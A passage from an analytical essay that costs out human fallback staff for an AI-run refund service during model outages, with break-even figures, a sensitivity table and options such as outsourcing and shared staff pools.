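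Stopping early works for robotaxis because a parked car blocks nobody and most riders can travel another way. These cases therefore support full dependence only where a product can stop without harming anyone and its customers have an alternative. The refund service can stop handling ordinary claims without harming anyone, but it meets neither condition for urgent ones.

### A break-even calculation

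Suppose the company pays four people $80,000 a year each to stay trained and be on call, or $320,000 in total. At the pessimistic disruption rate used earlier, its two providers are both down for about 61 hours a year. With nine urgent cases an hour, 61 × 9 = 549 cases arrive during those hours. If the four people protect all of them, the cover pays for itself when each case is worth at least:

320,000 ÷ 549 = $583

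Now add a 5% chance each year that the company has no usable model for 30 days. Such a month would bring 30 × 24 × 9 = 6,480 urgent cases, which averages out at 324 a year. The break-even value falls to:

320,000 ÷ (549 + 324) = $367

The prices and probabilities are invented, so it matters more how far the result moves when they change. Each row after the second changes one assumption in the $367 calculation:

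| Assumption | Urgent cases protected in an average year | Each must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Outages only | 549 | $583 |
| Outages and a 5% chance of a 30-day withdrawal | 873 | $367 |
| The chance of a withdrawal is 1% | 614 | $521 |
| The four people get no extra help during a withdrawal | 652 | $491 |
| Outages total 27 hours a year | 567 | $564 |
| No outage lasts longer than four hours | 324 | $988 |
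| A stored model covers all outages and half of the withdrawals | 162 | $1,975 |

The length of each outage matters more than the total hours. Urgent customers can wait four hours, so an outage shorter than that doesn't make anyone wait too long. If the 61 hours came as 22 outages of just under three hours each, the four people would protect no one from serious harm. If the hours came as five outages of about 12 hours, customers who arrived in the first eight hours of each would wait too long without the four people, who would protect about 360 cases in all. The company can check its logs to see which pattern is closer to what happened.

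Four people also couldn't handle a long withdrawal. Working 40 hours a week each, they could settle about 2,060 of the month's 6,480 urgent cases. Covering all the urgent cases around the clock would take about 13 full-time employees, so the original four might be most useful training the other nine.

The last row compares the four people to a rented machine with a downloaded model, which could handle every urgent case for $43,800 a year, less than a seventh of what the people cost. Once a company has such a machine, people add protection mainly when the company can't use any model, for example because of a legal ban or a fault that the stored model shares. The same 549 cases should therefore not be counted as a benefit of both options.

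The unchecked $100 advances are another option. Even if the company recovered none of the money, the advances would cost at most $54,900 for the 549 outage cases, plus an average of $32,400 a year for withdrawals. But an advance doesn't settle the claim, and $100 may not be enough to pay the rent.

The value of protecting one case is the hardest number to estimate. The average refund is $60, so spending $367 per case is justified only if it also prevents other losses, such as late fees, a missed rent payment or a customer who never returns. Most of this harm falls on the customer, so a company that counts only its own losses will probably decide against paying for staff, while a regulator that counts everyone's losses might favor it.

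An average also makes a rare disaster look like a small annual cost. In 19 years out of 20, the withdrawal doesn't happen, but in the other year, thousands of customers with urgent requests get no answer. A 5% annual chance becomes about 40% over ten years. A company that would not survive such a month has reason to pay more for a fallback than the break-even amount.

### Between the two

Most companies can choose something between a full human operation and none, such as **human cover for urgent functions only**. This is close to the recommendation of O'Brien and colleagues, who want fallbacks mainly for uses where an interruption could seriously harm people. The British regulators' method of setting a separate tolerance for each function also supports this option. At $80,000 a person, the 143 employees needed to settle every case by hand would cost more than $11 million a year. O'Brien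 and colleagues add that for some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, relying on a fallback could be riskier than limiting the AI's role from the start.

Staff who review the agents' work every day can keep their skills and do useful work between outages. Bainbridge's advice to let operators run the process by hand in every shift supports this arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues list rules requiring human oversight of critical decisions among their possible remedies, but expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more it costs them.

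If the four people spent half of a 40-hour week on review, they could decide 240 cases a week, or about 34 a day. They should record their own decision before they see the agent's, or they would be practising agreeing with it. If a fault made one decision in ten wrong, they would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one wrong decision within a day, even if the overall approval rate had not changed. The company could then charge half of their pay to quality control, which would reduce the cost of the fallback to $160,000 and the break-even value from $367 to $183.

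**A contract with an outside firm** could be cheaper still. A firm that settles claims by hand for several shops already has staff who do the work every day. If it charged $60,000 a year to be on call and $15 per case, the 873 cases in the average year would cost about $73,000, or $84 each. But the firm may have moved its own work to agents that use the same models, and its other clients may all call during the same outage. The contract should state how many people the firm will provide and allow surprise drills.

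A contract doesn't guarantee a working fallback. O'Brien and colleagues propose fallback clauses but concede that a developer's customers may ignore them or build a fallback that is too weak. Outside staff may also lack local knowledge. At the San Francisco hearing, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on operators in the Philippines to assess an emergency in the city, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

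**Shared industry arrangements** could spread the cost further. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI developers could copy the clubs in which shipowners pool large losses. The club would make it easier for a developer to withdraw a dangerous model by covering part of the resulting losses. It would need rules against free riders, such as developers that take few precautions because others share their losses. As they describe it, the club would pay developers, not the customers who lost the model.

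Smith and fellow scholar Matt Wansley argue that developers, regulators and local officials should plan together for emergencies. Their plans would cover lost communications, overloaded remote staff and a public that depends on automated vehicles. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that the city's supervisors have asked Waymo and city agencies to work with it on shared emergency procedures.

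Companies like the refund service could share trained people in the same way. If ten such companies each needed four people in an outage, and their outages came one or two at a time, a pool of eight would be enough. But if all ten rented the same model, one outage would require 40 people at once. The pool should therefore include companies that use different providers, and its members should agree beforehand whose urgent customers come first.
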